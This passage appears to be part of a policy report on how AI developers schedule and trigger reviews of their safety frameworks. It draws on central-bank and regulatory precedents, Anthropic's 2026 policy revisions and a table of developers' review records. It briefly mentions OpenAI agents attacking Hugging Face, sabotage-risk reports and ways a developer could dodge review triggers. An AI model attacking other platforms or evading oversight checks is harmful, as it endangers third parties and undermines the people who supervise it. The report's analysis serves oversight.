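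Boivin supported a formal review but doubted that it would speed up change. By his count, Canada had completed five renewals by 2016, and none had changed the framework. Involving the government gave the process democratic legitimacy but may also have added inertia. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Bank of Canada introduced a policy for unconventional tools outside the five-year cycle. But the crisis did change the 2011 review. The bank began by asking whether its inflation target should be lower, and ended by considering whether it should be higher and how much monetary policy should account for financial stability. The Federal Reserve has since held its own public reviews, in 2019–20 and 2025.

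### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer can copy the Canadian preparations with little effort. It can announce the month of its next review, say which parts of the framework are open to change, and invite criticism early enough to use it. A promise to review the framework "by 31 March" is better than a promise to do so "at least once a year", because everyone will know on 1 April whether the company has kept it. If the developer decides to change nothing, it can still publish what it examined. That would help outsiders tell a serious review from a perfunctory one, although a company can exaggerate how thorough its review was.

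Enforcement carries over less well to AI developers' frameworks. Apart from the annual reviews that California and the European Union now expect, a developer that misses its own date risks little beyond embarrassment. The EPA had a legal duty and a long history of being sued, and it was still late with five reviews out of six. A voluntary date is unlikely to work better, though some companies may have stronger reasons to be punctual, such as customers or staff who ask about the review.

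The Bank of Canada's agreement with the government covers a fixed period. If they let it expire without renewing it, no agreement would be in force for the following years. A developer usually approves its framework alone, and the old text stays in force however late the review is. It could create a similar deadline by promising not to launch a more capable model while a review is overdue. Leaders who wanted to launch would then have a reason to hold the review, but also a reason to rush it.

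Safety frameworks are also harder to monitor than inflation. Canada publishes its inflation rate every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2% target. An outsider can't check a safeguard against a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" in the same way. Developers have sometimes replaced a framework file without saying so, and a change that nobody notices carries none of the extra penalty that makes waiting worthwhile in the worked example. Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple rules applies here, since a cycle will restrain a developer more if the framework contains dates, numbers and named tests that a reader can check.

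The interval would need to be shorter than five years because AI models change much faster than the subjects of these older reviews. But shorter cycles leave less time for research and consultation, and they give developers more chances to loosen their frameworks.

Reputation also takes time to build. Macklem could point to 25 years in which the bank had kept inflation close to its target. When a developer has completed only one or two reviews, people have not yet learned to see an off-cycle change as unusual, so the harm from suspicion, which is 4 in the example, might be almost zero at first. It would grow only if the company kept to its dates for several years, including years when a change between reviews would have been convenient.

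## The case for revising whenever leadership sees the need

Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, none of them required by a scheduled review. The argument for revising this way is that a developer should correct its safety framework as soon as it finds a fault, and that the people who run the tests are well placed to find one.

Anthropic believes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning that safeguards should match the danger a model poses, the rules should change as the company learns, and other developers should be able to copy the result. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic called the policy a living document that it would keep revising as the technology evolved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their first frameworks in much the same terms, but both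 have since promised yearly reviews, so of the three only Anthropic leaves the timing entirely to its leaders.

Anthropic defends its freedom to revise in both its version log and its version 3.0 announcement, but it doesn't argue in either that a yearly review would do harm. The case against relying on scheduled reviews therefore has to be pieced together from what developers say about flexibility, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

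### Why a calendar may be too slow

Methods for testing AI models don't improve on a fixed schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It aimed to build an in-house method at least as good by January 2027, but had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It reached the goal in early October. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the new automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic made the comparisons itself, and they cover only its safeguards against biological weapons.

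Suppose a framework had named the bounty as the required test, and its next review was due the following February. The developer would have had to keep paying for a slower test that found less for four months, or break its own rule. But rapid change is also a reason to schedule more frequent reviews, since without a set date an outdated test may stay in place.

The people who apply a rule are often the first to notice that it doesn't work. In 2024, Anthropic's testers replaced the placeholder tasks in the policy with ones they considered a stronger test, although the wording arguably required the company to revise the policy first. Outside readers sometimes find problems that insiders miss. In version 3.0, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Outside readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems were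 improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning five weeks later.

If Anthropic had been able to change its policy only once a year, the ambiguity would have remained until February 2027. If faults are equally likely to surface on any day of the year, an annual review leaves them in place for six months on average. During that time, a rule that is too weak leaves people exposed to the danger, while one that is too strict can give a company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed the threshold, because it would then face very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for version 3.0.

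This argument counts against a review cycle only if the cycle forbids changes between scheduled dates, and no developer has adopted such a cycle. A company can promise a yearly review and still correct an ambiguous sentence between reviews. The argument is stronger against a waiting period for loosening rules, such as the six-month delay suggested in the previous section, because the developer would have to keep a rule it knew was too strict, though it could still tighten a weak rule immediately.

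### Promises that a developer does not expect to keep

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

Williams and Freund gave their own assessment of the change, not GovAI's, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the AI policy research organisation's blog. They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, especially because they thought the new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap helped compensate for the lost promise. They also argued that Anthropic had only three options.

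Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, though it believed it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and then used an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. In the first version of the policy, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought that relying on the clause would tempt the company to claim that its models added little to the overall danger, even when they added a lot.

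The remaining option was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. Williams and Freund preferred this because they wanted companies to be honest about their constraints rather than keep commitments "that won't be followed in practice".

The strongest argument for revising without waiting for a set date is probably that outsiders rely on what a framework says. Suppose a legislator votes against a strict law because she believes a developer will pause if its safeguards fall short, but the developer's leaders have already decided not to. If they wait until the next scheduled review to revise the framework, she and others will go on relying on a promise the developer no longer intends to keep.

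However, a developer could use the same argument to escape almost any commitment by announcing that it no longer intends to keep it. Whether a promise is realistic also depends partly on the company that made it. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still thought the promise had some effect, because it meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to the company's reputation. They expected a much weaker public reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and justified the release anyway.

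Many people had also believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The promise had therefore brought Anthropic more than two years of trust before the company explained how conditional the promise was. Williams and Freund largely accepted Anthropic's reasons but understood why some people now trusted its other commitments less.

They also worried about how competitors would respond. Many developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic had added. This is a drawback of "exportable" governance, since a company that invites others to copy its rules can't stop them from also copying its decisions to weaken those rules.

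Williams and Freund credited Anthropic with leaving its existing safeguards in place and promising a significant effort to match any competitor that had more effective ones, if it could do so at a similar cost. They thought it could also have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. In their view, whether the revision did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and what other companies did next.

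### Using the same freedom to tighten

Leaders who can revise a framework at any time can tighten it as well as loosen it. In April 2026, two months after version 3.0, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, though no scheduled review or named event required the change.

In a larger example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to bring the model's behaviour closer to human values. It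 had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. He also promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A framework that required action only after a serious incident would not have produced this delay, and a yearly review would have done so only if it fell in the autumn.

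Anthropic appears to have changed its practice without changing the text of its policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for future legislation and presents the company's actions as first steps towards following them voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Neither Mathur nor the Associated Press reported a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the new standards exist only as an internal decision, Anthropic could lower them again without publishing a new version of the policy or asking the board to approve one.

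It is less clear how free the decision was. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes AI-written articles, so this is weak evidence. But in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had promised to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap once a model reached the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic activated that commitment, some of the work it announced in November may have fulfilled an earlier promise.

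Anthropic was also under public pressure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. In its prospectus, Anthropic had discussed possible policy updates to keep humans in control of developing its models. Earlier in the month, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause, but critics, regulators or investors could still have had an influence.

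It is also hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors did not seem alarmed, though the rise may have had other causes.

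The benefit of the pretraining delay may also be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thought the true figure was slightly higher.

Lifland was more impressed by a measure that received less attention. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimated that if developers did this throughout the rapid acceleration he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development.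 Still, they suggest that a tightening can look like a large sacrifice and achieve little, and that outsiders should examine its likely effect before counting it in favour of leadership's discretion.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a different measure, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Neither Mathur nor the Associated Press mentions it. This pause would probably cost Anthropic more than starting training later, since it would hold back products the company could otherwise sell.

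### Who chooses the moment

Under ad hoc revision, the people who must carry out a commitment also decide when to reopen it. Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows why this worries critics. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model crossed the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

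On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

There is an innocent explanation. Anthropic had said the judgement was becoming too subjective, which is a reason to replace the threshold. It had also volunteered a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material, and it must have begun such a large rewrite well before 10 February. But the rewrite removed the duty just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that the duty did not yet apply.

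Defenders of discretion can reply that the developer has to publish its reasons. Anthropic explains each revision in its version log. It provides a redline for the small changes since February, but not for the rewrite itself. It explained its recent changes again in the introduction to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It also keeps an archive of the Roadmap goals it has met, postponed or abandoned.

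| Roadmap goal | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bug bounty with an in-house method | Completed it almost three months early | The automated system passed the test that the company had set |
| Study how its work would run under extreme security | Ten days before the deadline, postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September | It wanted the staff for a broader security goal |
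| Set a new goal on how long it keeps customers' data | Decided not to set one | Other internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Check its training against Claude's constitution, the published principles for the model's behaviour | Retired the goal 18 days after the target date | It was reconsidering which alignment goals were most effective |

Published reasons make a discretionary change much easier to assess. When Anthropic retired the constitution goal, it admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Readers can consider whether that is a good reason to stop, but they can't see the results of the checks. Anthropic also chose both the goal and when to retire it.

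A board that must approve every revision, as Anthropic's must, can stop a bad change before it takes effect, even if the public never hears of the proposal. But Anthropic already required board approval when it dropped its pause commitment, so the requirement doesn't prevent the company from greatly loosening its framework, and it may not be meant to. Now that the company is listed, its directors may also hear more from investors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told reporters he feared the listing would increase the pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

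Anthropic's employees can read the unredacted Risk Reports, which the public can't, and in 2026 the company expanded the channels through which they can report possible violations of the policy or ask about them informally. These channels help when leaders break a rule, but if leaders have properly changed the rule, there is no violation to report. An employee who thinks a revision is a mistake can argue against it internally or resign. Her objections are more likely to matter if she hears about it while it is still a draft.

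Outside critics usually have to wait for publication. In October 2026, about eight months after the revision, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's actions that he found troubling. Amodei replied publicly and at length, which the blogger thezvi praised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, but Anthropic did not restore the old commitment. Criticism has been more effective on smaller matters, such as the ambiguous threshold that readers noticed in the spring.

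Published reasons and public criticism can check a revision only if outsiders know about it, so neither works when a developer edits its framework silently. Board approval can still work in private, and so can staff objections if leaders tell staff about the proposal. Changes in practice that leave the text as it is are harder to control, because a board that approves only revisions of the text may never vote on them and there is no marked-up version to read.

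A commitment can weaken without any revision, as Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees shows. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the access that developers had granted but judged that it fell short of the promise, partly because the developers wanted to protect their intellectual property. He also said Amodei's essay did not explain how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely, or how it would then stop.

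Amodei does not think company discretion is enough. In the essay announcing the higher standards, he called for legislation to make safeguards mandatory, arguing that one developer's failure to follow safety standards could endanger the public even if most others complied.

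## The case for a calendar joined to defined triggers

A developer can promise to review its safety framework by a set date and also name events that will trigger an earlier review. The update clause might read, "We will review this framework by 31 March each year, and within 30 days of any event listed below." Leaders could still revise the text at other times, but they couldn't go much more than a year without reviewing it, and they would have to review it after any listed event.

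Google DeepMind uses a simple combination of calendar and trigger, updating its framework every year, or sooner if there are "reasonable grounds". The clause that Stelling and colleagues quote also covers failures to follow the framework, so a serious breach of the company's own rules could bring the update forward.

### What the date and the triggers each add

A review date matters most for changes that build up slowly. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a report on a conference about keeping rules up to date, gives an example from manufacturing. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because engineers were unsure about the casting process. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Their uncertainty faded gradually, so a list of triggers would probably not have prompted a review.

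Safety frameworks can become outdated gradually. For example, OpenAI's 2021 baseline for judging how much a model helps novices becomes a little less relevant every month. A scheduled review requires somebody to check whether the baseline still makes sense.

Triggers matter when something changes suddenly, such as when a developer discovers an unexpected dangerous ability in a new model two months after the framework's annual review.

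A published list of triggers also makes it easier for a developer to explain a change made between scheduled reviews. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the IRGC conference that regulators often need clearly defined trigger events before the public will accept a reform. Outsiders have less reason to be suspicious of an unscheduled revision if the developer named the event that prompted it in advance.

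### Planned adaptation in regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American regulators that update their rules as knowledge improves. They defined planned adaptation as requiring that a regulator commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified.

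Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The five included the EPA's air quality standards, which are reviewed on a five-year timetable, and aviation safety, where reviews depend on events. The National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to make them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the regulator and the White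 House had resisted the board's recommendations.

Drug safety comes closest to a mixed design. The Food and Drug Administration relied on doctors to report bad reactions to new drugs, but a doctor had to suspect a drug she had prescribed and find time to write a report. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine proposed that the agency also review everything known about each new drug after five years on the market, which would make up for the reports that doctors never sent.

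In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Before its leaders discuss the text of its framework, an AI developer could likewise ask an outside evaluator whether new evidence undermines it. Regular reviews also need money. Scientists reviewed American nutrition standards about every five years until the programme lost its core funding. After that, they reviewed them only when they could find sponsors.

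McCray and colleagues showed that planned adaptation is possible but did not test whether it leads to better rules. They also found that the push for it came from outside the agencies, usually from Congress. A developer that voluntarily adopted a demanding version would be doing something regulators rarely did.

Recent proposals for AI are mostly aimed at governments. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its second-highest mark for adaptability to countries with a clear process for regular review, and its highest to those that add triggers based on specific technological advances. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses triggers for assessing AI systems that companies use internally. These triggers include signs of sophisticated deception, use for certain types of task, and patterns of worrying behaviour in incident reports. A developer could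 use the same events to trigger reviews of its framework.

### Choosing the triggers

| Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **A jump in capability** | The developer's testers, or an outside evaluator with access to the model | Test less often, or choose a test on which its models improve slowly |
| **A serious incident** | Usually the developer, unless a victim, journalist or regulator reveals it first | Call the incident minor, or blame a customer |
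| **A threshold reached** | Senior executives, relying on the testers' report | Treat a borderline result as falling below the threshold |
| **A failed safeguard** | The security team or the team that monitors misuse | Repair the fault and call it routine maintenance |
| **A new legal duty** | Legislators or a regulator | Write a separate document for the law and leave the original alone |

A developer that uses a capability trigger should compare each new model with the one it had at its last review. Suppose it instead promised a review whenever a new model was twice as capable as the one before. Four successive 1.5-fold improvements would never require a review, although together they amount to a fivefold increase. The developer should also count models that only its staff use, because otherwise it could postpone a review by postponing a release.

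Public incidents are hard to ignore. OpenAI, for example, decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A less public incident is easier to dismiss, so someone outside the product teams should decide how serious it was. Near misses should count too, as they do in aviation.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, had a threshold trigger. When Anthropic moved a model to stronger safeguards, it also had to update the policy with any higher threshold for which those safeguards would not be enough. It had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it, so it could not avoid the update just by calling the evidence unclear.

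However, if a threshold is much too high, no model will reach it, so it will never trigger a review. The developer then has to rely on the scheduled review or another trigger to discover the mistake.

A developer could set a numerical threshold for failed safeguards, such as reviewing its framework whenever outsiders get past the same safeguard twice in six months. The developer could still look less hard for failures, so this trigger works best alongside regular outside testing.

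A new legal duty is the easiest trigger to verify because the law has a public date. But a review prompted by a law can bypass the main framework, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic, which wrote separate legal documents, or loosen it, as it did at Microsoft.

### Anthropic's former rule for retesting models

Anthropic once combined a trigger based on measured change with a time limit, but only in its rule for testing models. The policy itself had no review date.

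Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to run its full set of tests when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judging by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra computing power that would have produced it. If a new model scores as well as the old one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times as much computing power, effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic could have achieved this by using four times the computing power, or by using twice as much with algorithms that made each unit twice as useful.

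A model can also improve after its main training, for instance when someone finds better prompts or connects it to new tools. Anthropic had no good way to measure these gains, so it set a six-month limit to cover any that the fourfold rule could miss. Naver has used a similar rule for its own tests, with a three-month limit and a sixfold increase.

Anthropic's rule had weaknesses as a trigger, since the company did the measuring itself, called its method an open research question, and said it might replace that method. But the officer responsible for the policy could order the full tests before either condition applied, and the clause did not give the officer power to skip them. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. A developer could similarly bring forward the next review of its framework whenever a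 model comes close to a threshold.

### How much can change between reviews

Growth in METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how quickly models improve. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

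If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 2.8-fold between six-monthly ones. A developer whose best model could do one-hour tasks at one annual review would have a model that could do eight-hour tasks at the next.

The result depends heavily on which years METR includes:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
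| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 4.1-fold |

These doubling times are approximate, not least because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, after it had published them.

Suppose a developer reviews its framework at every doubling, and doublings come every four months. A fault that appeared on a random day would wait an average of two months for the next review, compared with six under an annual cycle.

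Progress may be less regular. If the horizon doubled at the end of January, February and March and then stayed flat, the next review after March would be the annual one in December. The average wait would be three and a half months, because most faults would appear during the nine-month gap. Without the annual date, that gap could continue indefinitely.

Task length doesn't measure risk. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model could double its time horizon without becoming any better at helping a novice make a biological weapon, or become much more dangerous in biology while its horizon barely changed. One of the main researchers behind the method warned in a note published by METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve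 using a computer visually.

The measurement is too imprecise to identify a single doubling reliably. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The error has typically been about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between models.

The tests can also become too easy. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also does not measure every new model, so a developer that relied on its results might never get one for its own model.

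A developer could also influence the number. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an earlier set of tasks, pointed out that only 14 of them fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's score. A developer hoping to avoid a review could keep its model's score down by neglecting those tasks. A safer trigger would use a separate test for each danger in the framework and require a jump well above the margin of error.

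### Vague triggers

Critics of the mixed design can fairly object that a vague trigger, such as "reasonable grounds", gives discretion back to leadership. The review date still limits how long leaders can ignore a problem.

Precise triggers have the opposite weakness, because nobody can list every danger in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards may be better on balance because they let regulators respond to unexpected information. But a developer deciding whether its own framework is out of date has an interest in the answer, unlike a regulator judging somebody else's conduct.

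A developer can combine precise events that always require a review with a general clause that covers surprises. Vagueness in the general clause does little harm if the developer can use it only to add reviews, not to skip others.

The developer can also take on the burden of showing that a review is unnecessary. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a similar approach in DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft systems. The standard defines which changes to a tool require a new approval, and the applicant must show that a change does not matter. An AI developer could likewise promise to hold a review after any listed event unless it publishes its reasons for thinking the framework is unaffected. Leaders would still decide whether to hold the review, but outsiders could examine their reasoning.

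Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University suggested at the IRGC conference that regulators could ask a "red team" to look for ways around a rule before it takes effect. A developer could do the same with its draft triggers.

### Too many reviews, or reviews at a bad time

Frequent triggers could exhaust reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives this warning about outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks. Even its most ambitious option is an annual check without triggers, because more frequent checks might not be worthwhile. Reconsidering a few thresholds should usually take less work than these checks, which can involve interviews, internal records and technical tests, but the concern still applies.

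A developer could make triggered reviews less frequent by requiring a larger jump in capability. If task length doubles every four months, a fourfold trigger would require a review every eight months, and an eightfold trigger only once a year. The developer could also keep most triggered reviews narrow. After a safeguard fails, it could re-examine that safeguard and the rules that depend on it, and leave everything else for the annual review. The narrow review should not reset the annual deadline, or a company could hold a small review in February to avoid the full one due in March.

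Timing is a harder problem, because a triggered review can bring back the pressure that a fixed date was supposed to avoid. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer suddenly faces expensive safeguards and perhaps a delayed launch. The developer could let triggered reviews tighten the framework immediately but hold any loosening until the annual review. This has the same drawback as any waiting period for loosening, so it makes most sense for the commitments that leaders would be most tempted to drop before a launch.

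## Whether review schedules have been kept

So far, only Google DeepMind's record clearly matches the review schedule it promised, and only xAI seems to have missed a review date. The other developers either set no date for reviewing their frameworks or set one that outsiders can't confirm was kept. Most promised only to review the text, and a review that changes nothing leaves no public trace.

Zhu lists versions published up to September 2026. The table shows those dates alongside what each developer had promised. The gap is the number of days between consecutive labelled versions.

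| Developer | Promise | Versions | Longest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | No interval for reviewing the framework | Nine, from 19 September 2023 to 8 July 2026 | 392 days | No date to judge |
| **Google DeepMind** | "Periodically" in 2024; yearly by December 2025 | 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025, 17 April 2026 | 263 days | Kept |
| **Meta** | Expected to update, with no date | 3 February 2025, 7 April 2026 | 428 days | No date to judge |
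| **Microsoft** | A discussion every six months; every twelve since February 2026 | 8 February 2025, 1 February 2026 | 358 days | Not observable, then changed |
| **Naver** | A goal of testing its AI systems every quarter | 17 June 2024, 7 July 2026 | 750 days | Not observable, then dropped |
| **OpenAI** | A "living document" at first; yearly review since April 2025 | 18 December 2023, 15 April 2025 | 484 days | Not observable |
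| **xAI** | Reportedly, a revised version within three months | 10 and 20 February, 20 August and 30 December 2025, 30 June 2026 | 182 days | Missed, if the report is right |
| **Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, NVIDIA** | Each says something about updating; G42 names a trigger | One each | None | Not observable |

A developer can go a long time between framework versions without missing a scheduled date. Naver went 750 days without a new version and broke no promise about its framework, because its quarterly goal concerned its systems. Anthropic's gaps between versions ranged from 27 to 392 days, and the four shortest all fell between February and July 2026. The longest came before the second version, which a yearly cycle would have produced only about four weeks sooner.

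A framework can also change without a new version number. By 28 March 2025, 53 days after publishing its first framework, Meta had replaced the file with a changed one under the same version number. Zhu judged two of the changes material. After one of them, the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones. Anyone relying on version numbers would have seen no change until April 2026.

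### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind issued new versions after 263, 230 and 207 days, so it would have met a yearly deadline each time. Its next update is due by 17 April 2027.

A new version of a framework is good evidence that somebody examined the parts that changed, but weaker evidence that anybody examined the rest. Zhu traced 39 commitments from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework to version 3.1. The company materially changed 16 of them and left 23 as they were. It may have reconsidered all 23 and found them sound, or it may not have looked at them.

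OpenAI's first yearly review of version 2 was due by 15 April 2026. The company issued no new version, and it had not promised to announce the result of a review, so it is unclear whether the review took place or how thorough it was.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to that threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met it. The company was still applying version 2, by then 504 days old, and Zhu found no newer version that month.

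The model therefore seems to have reached Critical before the update arrived, contrary to expectation, though this broke no promise. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards for Astra, but it began the rewrite four months after the yearly review was due, in response to a breach and a test result. If OpenAI held that review, it either did not see the need for a rewrite or did not act on that need in time.

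In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses sandboxes, monitoring and blocking safeguards from training to release. A developer can introduce such measures before revising its framework to require them.

### Microsoft's six-monthly discussions

Under Microsoft's first framework, staff had to discuss possible improvements by about 8 August 2025 and again by about 8 February 2026.

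It is hard to tell whether Microsoft held the first discussion of improvements to its framework, due in the summer of 2025, because it published no new version then and had not committed to reporting on the discussion. It almost certainly held the second, since it issued a revised framework the following February. The revision halved the frequency of these discussions.

Microsoft's six-month promise lasted one year. Outsiders could not check whether the company met the first deadline, and at the second it replaced the promise. The next discussion is now due by February 2027, rather than by August 2026 as the old clause would have required.

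Microsoft attributed its change from six-monthly to yearly reviews to its regulatory obligations. California's yearly requirement had taken effect a month earlier, so Microsoft was now reviewing only as often as the law required. It might have lengthened the interval anyway if the six-monthly discussions had raised few issues.

### Naver's quarterly tests

Naver, a South Korean internet company, had a more demanding schedule on paper. It aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter for the risk that people might lose control of them, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. But this schedule covered the AI systems, so a company could follow it without ever reviewing its own framework.

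In July 2026, after about eight quarters, Naver dropped its rule requiring quarterly tests. It now assesses systems before launch and evaluates them afterwards. Zhu found that Naver had announced the change in a press release, saying it was replacing a single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use and impact. But it is not possible to tell from the version record whether Naver carried out the eight rounds of tests.

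Naver's sixfold condition probably made little difference, because the quarterly date would normally have arrived first. A sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, so performance would have to double every 35 days to bring a test forward within a quarter. METR's fastest estimate for the time horizon of leading models was a doubling every 89 days, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about 230 days. Naver may have measured performance differently, and a new generation of its models could have brought a sudden jump. A developer that combines a date with a trigger should check that the trigger could be met before the date.

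### xAI's draft

xAI reportedly promised in its February 2025 draft to publish a revised version within three months. If the three months ran from 10 February, the revision was due on 10 May. The company published its next full version on 20 August, 102 days after that date.

xAI did reissue the draft on 20 February 2025, only ten days after the first. A very literal reader might say that this kept the promise. But Zhu found just one material change among the 42 commitments he traced between the two drafts, and the second was still a draft.

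This lapse is visible because xAI reportedly promised a new text. If it had promised only to review the draft within three months, it could have published the same documents on the same days, and nobody could have shown that it was late.

The next two versions of xAI's framework came after 132 and 182 days, both quicker than any revision by Google DeepMind. But xAI published no explanation of any of its changes.

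### Frameworks that have never changed

Five developers had only one labelled version when Zhu compiled his list:

- Magic, 2 July 2024
- G42, 6 February 2025
- Amazon, 9 February 2025
- Cohere, 11 February 2025
- NVIDIA, 17 February 2025

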